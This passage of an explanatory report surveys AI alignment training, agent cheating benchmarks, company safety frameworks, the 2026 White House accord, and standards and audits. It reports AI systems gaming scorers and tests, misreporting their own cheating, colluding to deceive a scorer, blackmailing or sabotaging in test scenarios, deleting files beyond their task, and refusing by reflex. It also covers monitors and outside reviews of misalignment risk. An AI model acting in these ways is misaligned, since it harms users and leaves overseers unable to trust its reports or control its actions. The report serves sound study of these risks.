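1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 3 means about 95%. Lastly, a reinforcement learning program adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had imitated people. Without the penalty, the model tends to find odd answers that score well and that nobody would want.

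The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only a text the user supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. When researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, however, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness first when rating answers for training, and a model that is good at following instructions will also follow harmful ones. Human feedback trains a model to do what raters reward, so it limits the model only if the raters reward refusals.

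DeepMind set explicit rules for its chatbot Sparrow that September. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists 23 of them, including one against making assumptions about the user that the conversation does not support. Raters chose the best of several answers, as at OpenAI, and also tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule during a reasonable conversation. DeepMind used the conversations from these attempts to train a classifier that estimated whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and added its estimate to the reward used to train Sparrow.

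Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of conversations in which raters tried to make it do so, about a third as often as DeepMind's earlier chatbot. That rate is far too high for a rule that protects someone's life, and a determined attacker would surely have succeeded more often than a paid rater with one conversation. But DeepMind measured violations of each rule separately, so it could see which rules needed more work. Asking raters only whether an answer was "good" would not have distinguished rude answers from dangerous ones.

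### Constitutional AI

Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, and the raters have to read a lot of unpleasant text. A developer that changes a rule also has to collect new ratings. In December 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* proposed replacing people's ratings of harm with a model's ratings, based on a short list of written principles called the "constitution". The method still uses people's ratings of helpfulness.

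In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request. It is then given one of 16 principles, drawn at random, criticises its answer against that principle and revises the answer. Anthropic trains the model on the revised answers. In the second stage, the model produces two answers to a request, and a model judges which of them fits a principle better. Anthropic uses many of these judgements to train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning, as at OpenAI.

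Anthropic also wanted its assistant to stop evading difficult questions. An earlier version often replied with a flat "I can't answer that", which raters had rewarded because it was harmless. The new model was meant to explain its objections, and raters judged it less harmful than models trained on human ratings of harm. With too much training, though, it became preachy and added stock phrases of comfort to most of its replies. Training a model on judgments based on written principles can therefore teach it to score well without giving better answers, as training on human ratings can.

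The written list makes the limits easier to inspect, because an outsider can read 16 principles but not tens of thousands of ratings. The outsider still cannot tell from the list how the model will apply the principles. The researchers also chose the principles themselves, in a fairly ad hoc way.

### Training on reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude that is much longer than the earlier version and explains the reasons for its instructions. The company expected explanations to be more likely than bare rules to produce good values in training. The earlier version relied more on explicit principles than on judgement in particular situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

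In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested that expectation on older Claude models. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did one of these things in 22% of cases. They then gave the model different kinds of extra training, measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads.

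| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also discussing its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The AI advises a *user* who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first kind of training achieved little, although it looks like the obvious remedy. Showing the reasoning helped much more. Training on advice to users worked as well as training on the largest set of similar situations, with one twenty-eighth of the text, even though the model only talked in this training and had to act in the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial, and the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece to fit the constitution better.

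Low scores in the table can mean different things. A model trained on situations like the test may have learned to behave well only in the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such situations, and the model's rate of blackmail was near zero, but in quite different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This kind of training can even make matters worse, because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the problem. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of tests, which is some evidence that its improvement was general.

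Anthropic's researchers tested their own company's models with their own tests, and the models were less capable than those of late 2026. The comparison between kinds of training is still informative because all the versions were given the same tests. It also gives some support to the constitution's approach. In a related experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. That is a large effect for reading material, but the model still blackmailed people in nearly one case in five.

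### Agents that cheat

Most of the safety training Anthropic gave the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tool use. An agent that can run programs can fail in more ways. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about agents. About 17% concern destructive actions, and 121 (3.4%) describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them. They also can't be used to estimate how common these problems are, because people seldom post about an agent that worked as intended.

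Gray Swan tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In December 2026, the rates ranged from almost zero to more than half of runs.

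| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These scores are imprecise enough that the order of the models near the top is uncertain. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance cannot explain a gap between 1% and 63%. All of these models are highly capable, so the gap suggests that a model can be highly capable without cheating often. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

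The rates depend heavily on the task. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating on hacking exercises tried to cheat. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the models AISI tested are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's tests, and hacking exercises reward agents for finding unexpected ways in.

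AISI also asked the models about their conduct afterwards, and the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described what they had done as permitted. Either way, a company cannot rely on an agent's own account of whether it stayed within its limits.

The easiest limit to add is an instruction not to cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested this on 22 models with 23 hacking tasks. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs without such an instruction, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure. The instruction is well worth including, but four of the models cheated more with a warning than without one, and others switched from one forbidden method to another. Kouremetis wrote for Dreadnode, a security company with an interest in finding such problems,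 though the team checked all 1,518 runs individually.

Agents also learn from one another. Faisal reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how such behaviour spreads. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

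Vaid's results matter for filter design because the usual filter checks one output, blocks it and leaves the record in place. If other agents can read that record, they may still learn how to cheat from the blocked attempt. A company that runs many agents would probably do better to move rejected work out of their shared files to a place where only people can see it.

One of Gray Swan's scenarios closely resembles the example from 1994. An agent had to free space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A dont-disturb constraint on files in use would have forbidden this only if the agent had known which files were in use, and Weld and Etzioni assumed that an agent would know this. A permission system that kept the agent from deleting other teams' files would not have needed that knowledge,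 but it would also have stopped the agent from deleting files those teams had abandoned, which may have been most of the job.

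## Company policies, review boards and safety frameworks

Engineers can set an agent's permissions, but they rarely decide whether it goes on sale. In a large AI company, several groups share that decision. Lawyers, policy staff and researchers write the rules. The product team describes what it wants to launch, and reviewers check the plan against the rules and can ask for changes or refuse it. If the team appeals, senior executives decide, and the chief executive can overrule them. The board can replace the chief executive but seldom looks at individual products. Outsiders can usually read the rules but rarely learn which products the reviewers stopped or which exceptions the executives allowed.

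Google set up such a system in 2018. By that December it had a team for first assessments, a group of senior experts to advise, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. The company said it had completed more than 100 reviews and was holding back a general-purpose facial recognition service. In 2020 its cloud division turned away a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because reviewers feared that the AI would repeat old biases. Refusing a paying customer is decent evidence that the reviews had some force. But the public didn't learn of the refusal until Reuters reported it a year later, and the council's executives answered to the same chief executive as the people who sold the software.

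### Google's weapons pledge

Google's review system grew out of an employee protest. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. After employees learned of the contract, nearly 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI Principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. He added that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

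That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it might have dropped out anyway.

In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two of its senior executives, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer rule out weapons. Google dropped the pledge after more than six years, when growing military demand for AI had made it more costly to keep.

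The only real thing enforcing the pledge was the staff's willingness to protest and leave. That threat was probably weaker by 2025, because Google had fired about 50 workers in 2024 after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### The outside council and Gebru's departure

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. The council could have advised Google but not stopped a product, so dissolving it removed a source of criticism without changing who made the decisions.

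The dispute over Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, concerned a 2020 paper she wrote with Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models. Gebru and her co-authors warned of the energy used to train the models, the prejudice they absorb from web text, and their ability to write fluently without understanding. Google was building such models itself, and a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it.

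Google said the paper fell short of the company's standards. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the team had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline, though the rules required two weeks. He said Gebru had set conditions for staying, including that she be told the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper, and that Google had accepted her resignation.

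Gebru says that Google fired her and that she had not resigned. She says she had asked for an explanation of the review and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused. Google ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity work was pointless. Her supporters said that Google often approved papers at shorter notice.

Both accounts agree that she raised the possibility of leaving and that Google chose the date. They also agree that managers could keep Google's name off a critical paper by using a review written by people whose identities she did not know. The paper's quality doesn't settle whether that was a good arrangement. A company may reasonably check its scientists' work, but outsiders who rely on those scientists for warnings need to know when the company has held one back.

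### Promises about rivals and customers

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, and to help that project instead. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI made the promise because it feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety.

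The promise addresses the right problem, but OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how good the rival's chances are, and its staff and investors would lose a great deal if it decided that a rival qualified. The condition also suits a race with one clear leader, but by 2026 several companies were within months of one another, and each could plausibly have thought itself the safest.

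Limits on customers are easier to carry out, since a company only has to decline a sale. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies restricted their facial recognition software within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell to US police departments until there was a national law. The companies already knew of the technology's problems, since the Gender Shades study had reported two years earlier that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

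Microsoft said it had no US police departments as customers for the technology, so it gave up only future sales. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, after Congress had passed no relevant law. Specialised firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to police, so the pauses changed which companies supplied the software more than whether police could get it.

Microsoft went further in June 2022 with the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which turned six principles into 17 goals and required teams to assess a system's likely effects on people early in development. Microsoft then withdrew features that were supposed to infer emotions, age and gender from a face. It said that scientists do not agree on what emotions are and that the inferences did not hold across different groups. It closed the features to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year to stop using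 them. Customers who wanted to identify people by their faces had to apply and state their purpose. These changes took a required procedure and staff with the authority to apply it, whereas McNamara and colleagues found no effect of this kind when they merely showed people a code of ethics.

The same month, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published joint advice on deploying them. They told developers to publish usage rules, enforce them by monitoring and filtering, test for unintended harm, document known weaknesses, and treat the people who label data with respect. Most of these practices are now routine. The companies did not say at what point a model would be too dangerous to sell.

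### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, a developer names in advance the abilities it considers dangerous, sets a threshold for each, and says which safeguards it will have in place if a model crosses one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

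Anthropic followed these steps for biological weapons. Its threshold was a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use such a weapon. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company ran a small trial that asked people to plan how to acquire one. One group had only the internet, and the other could also use the model with its safeguards removed. Experts gave the internet-only group's plans about 25% of the available marks and the other group's about 63%.

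Anthropic decided that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it did not conclude that it had. Under its policy, that was enough reason to apply the next level of protection. The company used filters trained to block help with such weapons and strengthened security against theft of the weights, including by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

Each part of this conditional rule can fail separately. The trial may miss an ability that a more skilled user would bring out. The threshold may be too high, or too vague to show when a model has crossed it. The safeguards may not work. The company decides whether the trial, threshold and safeguards are adequate, and it also needs the revenue.

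### Changes to the thresholds and the promises

Anthropic's 2023 policy also committed the company to pause training if its safeguards were not ready in time. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin says version 3 of the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" where the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). He adds that Anthropic created a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. Amodei replied that the company needed both changes for flexibility. OpenAI had loosened its own framework in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

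These clauses make commercial sense, and they can also be defended on safety grounds, since a company that stops alone leaves the lead to less careful rivals. But the original promises were valuable mainly because they would bind a company even when stopping was expensive. Anthropic's training delay of November 2026, which no rule required, shows that a company can hold back without such a promise, though outsiders now have less information for predicting when a company will do so.

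Thresholds have also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is reasonable, since the first thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist. But a company that revises a threshold as its models approach it will still look as though it is changing the rule to suit itself, and outsiders need its evidence to judge whether the revision is justified.

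### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has seen more of this evidence than most outsiders. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that led to catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible", and the company published a review by METR alongside it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Meta and OpenAI also let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public text.

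By August, Anthropic had raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" after its models carried out cyberattacks during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). To support its rating on misalignment, the company argues in its August report that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is small, that severe unknown faults are unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any that exist. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

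In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July had been low, but gave a different main reason, that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did.

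A low rating that depends on the models' limited ability will not last long if they keep improving as they have. On this reading, Anthropic had not yet needed its framework for the purpose it was written to serve.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It did neither, and they changed no conclusions during its check. A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants.

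The October review partly answers the worry about friendship, since METR published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, but it doesn't answer the point about authority. In September Amodei had proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

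Greater access has also brought more secrecy. METR had far more of Anthropic's private data for its next assessment, which covered how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can check little of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. That is a fair reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but it would not apply to a regulator sworn to secrecy.

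### The White House accord

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from companies to test models before public release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), which treats President Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026 as a continuation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

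On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. First, a company needs controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and keep the models from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

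In principle, this corrects the weakness of Google's 2018 system, in which everybody reported to management, but much depends on who fills the roles. Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the signatories did not define who may audit or what counts as independence. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and an auditor could judge controls it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the definitions are plainly missing.

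The accord has no stated penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The text leaves room for later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei, who called the accord "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as settled.

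In December the six companies added dates to their promises. By the end of the month each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies *aim* to hold a board committee meeting by then. These dates make the promises easier to check, for example by looking at whether each company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company will write the standards that its auditor applies.

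### What the companies ask of government

Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the policy statements of five developers. The developers differ widely on who should control a release.

| Company | Control over a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models and can block a dangerous one | Independent assessors, with random assignment |
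| OpenAI | An existing federal centre does the testing; no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
| Google | The developer certifies its own model to a body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A regulator licenses powerful models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
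| Meta | No review before release; the government sees models during training | None proposed |

Microsoft's entry comes from a 2023 paper and may be out of date. Google's proposal would be easiest to comply with for a company that wrote itself an undemanding process. Meta argues that even a month's delay could end the United States' lead, but it may object less to audits. It signed an accord that requires an outside auditor, though it doesn't mention one in its own policy statement.

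A company's public position can also differ from what it asks for in private. Anthropic says it opposes a federal law that would override state laws unless that law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Mowshowitz discusses a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden a good deal of state law. Calvin reads the draft as also making it very hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better.

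### Self-regulation on its record

People who favour self-regulation argue that companies know their models best and can act faster than legislators. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open. The record supports the argument about speed. The facial recognition pauses took days, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within about a month of disclosing that its models had broken into real systems. But companies can remove limits just as quickly, and Google dropped its weapons pledge without a vote, a hearing or notice.

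The argument from knowledge applies to companies as a whole more than to the people in charge. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI's executives pressed for faster model testing and that staff concerns about security went unheeded, months before its models hacked Hugging Face. The people who had the knowledge could not stop the work. The accord's board committee might have helped if the warnings had reached it.

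Critics such as Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, want public oversight because a company's interests can differ from the public's. Competition widens that gap, and OpenAI's framework includes competition as a reason to relax requirements. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

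Amodei's answer is what he calls the "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that responsible practice is possible and the others follow. The frameworks offer some support for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within eight months of Anthropic's. The same companies later loosened their terms, so competitors can evidently copy looser terms too.

Most of the limits that lasted cost the companies little. Microsoft lost little by withdrawing software that guessed at emotions, and at first lost nothing by refusing police departments that were not its customers. Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to stop training could each have cost billions, and neither survived in its original form. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is the clearest exception, though Anthropic can end it at any time.

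## Technical standards, documentation and audits

The auditors that the White House accord requires will check each AI company against standards the company wrote for itself. Financial auditors apply rules that the company they audit did not write and cannot change. A technical standard could give AI auditors similar rules, if people can agree on its contents and companies have a reason to follow it.

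### From draft to certificate

The members of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, are national bodies such as Britain's BSI. When one of them proposes a standard and enough others agree to work on it, a group of experts drafts it. The committee responsible comments on successive versions, and then the national bodies vote. The draft passes if two thirds of the committee's voting members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against it. The process typically takes about three years. At IEEE, individual engineers usually vote, and a draft needs 75% approval. Most of the experts work unpaid or on their employers' time, which favours companies that can spare staff for years of meetings.

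ISO does not issue certificates. An organisation that wants one hires a certification company, which a national accreditation body has usually checked for competence. The auditors read the organisation's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. Once the organisation has corrected any serious failures, it gets its certificate, usually for three years with a shorter check every year. Because the organisation pays its auditors, they have a reason to be lenient, and accreditation only partly removes that incentive.

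Standards are voluntary, but buyers and legislatures can give companies reasons to follow them. A hospital, for example, can refuse to buy software from a company without a certificate. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods. UL can't ban an unsafe toaster, but people look for its mark. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects some companies that find their own violations in an internal review and otherwise substantially follow NIST's guidance on AI risk. In the EU, regulators presume that a company following an officially listed ("harmonised") standard meets the legal duties that the standard covers. A company can show compliance in other ways, but that is usually harder and more expensive.

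### Datasheets and model cards

Auditors also need records, and in 2018 AI developers had no standard way of keeping them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed an idea from electronics, where even the simplest component has a datasheet with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A skewed collection of photographs can bias every model trained on it, much as a faulty capacitor can disrupt a whole circuit.

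A datasheet for a dataset covers why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what it is suitable for, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Its questions include who paid for the work, whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw their consent, and how much the workers who collected it earned. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change the plan. They oppose automating the answers because they want creators to think about them. They also note that a datasheet does not verify what a dataset contains.

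*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for trained models, one or two pages long with nine sections. The paper includes a completed card for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | Entry for the smile detector (shortened) |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018; a neural network that first learned face recognition |
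| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing pictures to blind people; not suitable for detecting emotions |
| Factors | Results by sex and age group; skin type, camera and lighting may matter too, but the data has no labels for them |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Training data | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
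| Evaluation data | A separate part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of each error rate for each group; many "smiling" verdicts on older men are wrong |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the researchers inferred nothing new about them |
| Caveats | No results by race or skin type; only two categories for sex |

The card needs several error rates because they answer different questions. Let FP be the number of unsmiling faces that the program calls smiling, TN the unsmiling faces it gets right, and TP the smiles it finds. Then

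false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN),
false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP).

Suppose a program wrongly labels 5% of unsmiling faces as smiling and correctly labels 90% of smiling ones. In a group where half the people are smiling, about 5% of its "smiling" labels are wrong. If only a fifth are smiling, 18% are wrong, even though the program's error rates on smiling and unsmiling faces are the same. The smile detector's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" labels that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. A reader also needs the false positive rate, the share of unsmiling faces labeled as smiling, to tell whether the program mislabels older men's faces more often or older men smile less in photographs.

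Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's reliability depends on the person who writes it. They doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards, and also recommended outside audits.

### An internal audit in five stages

In 2020, Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit that uses both documents. Their paper, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, applies the audit to two imaginary projects, one for a photo booth company that wants a smile to trigger its cameras and one for a client that wants software to screen for child abuse.

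In the first stage, scoping, the auditors compare the product's purpose with the company's principles and ask whom it could affect, but barely examine the software. At this point the photo booth looks harmless, but the screening tool could contribute to a child's death or separate a family that should have stayed together.

In the next stage, mapping, the auditors find out who built each part of the system, interview those people, and start a list of ways the system could fail. They find another problem with the booth, which may not work for some autistic people or for people from cultures where a photograph is a formal occasion.

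In the third stage, the auditors collect the documents, including datasheets and model cards, and can make engineers write any that are missing. The booth's datasheet shows that only 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. The auditors then test the system by trying to make it fail, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.

The last stage is reflection, when auditors and engineers compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs. The booth can probably go ahead after the company retrains it on more varied faces and adds a screen that asks customers for permission. The company may have to cancel the screening tool.

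The procedure doesn't settle how close the error rates for different groups have to be. Safety engineers usually have a threshold below which they tolerate a risk, but Raji and colleagues could only suggest that the field of AI ethics develop one. They also admitted that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit.

### Standards before and just after ChatGPT

ISO and the IEC founded a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. In 2022 it published a common vocabulary, which matters to auditors because they can't apply a rule consistently if they disagree about what counts as an AI system. Three other documents from this period describe how to look for risks, but the organisations using them decide how much risk is acceptable.

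In April 2020, UL published UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The manufacturer has to write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A manufacturer that says its car will stop for a pedestrian at night, for example, has to explain why the sensors are good enough and supply the test results. An independent assessor looks for gaps in the safety case. The standard lists many hazards to consider but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

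In 2021, after publishing ethical principles, IEEE issued IEEE 7000, a procedure for engineers who have to apply such principles. Engineers identify the people a system will affect, find out what those people value, rank the values, and turn them into testable requirements. They therefore face disputes over words like "fairness" early, while principles, in Mittelstadt's view, only postpone them. The procedure leaves a record of these disputes but doesn't specify how to resolve them.

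NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework at the request of the US Congress, circulated drafts in 2022 and issued it in January 2023. It has four functions, which would apply to the bank's chatbot as follows. Under *govern*, the bank decides who is responsible for the chatbot and who can switch it off. Under *map*, it works out what customers will use the chatbot for and whom a mistake would hurt. Under *measure*, it tests, for example, how often the chatbot misstates a fee. Under *manage*, it decides whether to repair, restrict or withdraw the chatbot, and prepares for accidents. The framework is voluntary and has no passing score.

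### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing test collections, so the researchers built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

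The older collections would have largely hidden this. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the people in one of them, so a 34.7% error rate for that group would add only 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. They made up 21.3% of the new collection, where the same error rate adds 7.4 points.

The researchers gave the companies the results privately in December 2017 and published them with the companies' names two months later. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. For each program, it compared the error rates of the groups the program handled worst and best.

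| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 (percentage points) | Gap in August 2018 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions within 190 days of the private warning. Kairos and Amazon may have improved too, but nobody had tested them in 2017, so the table can't show how much of the difference was due to naming. Still, the audit very likely had some effect, because the changes came quickly and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced theirs.

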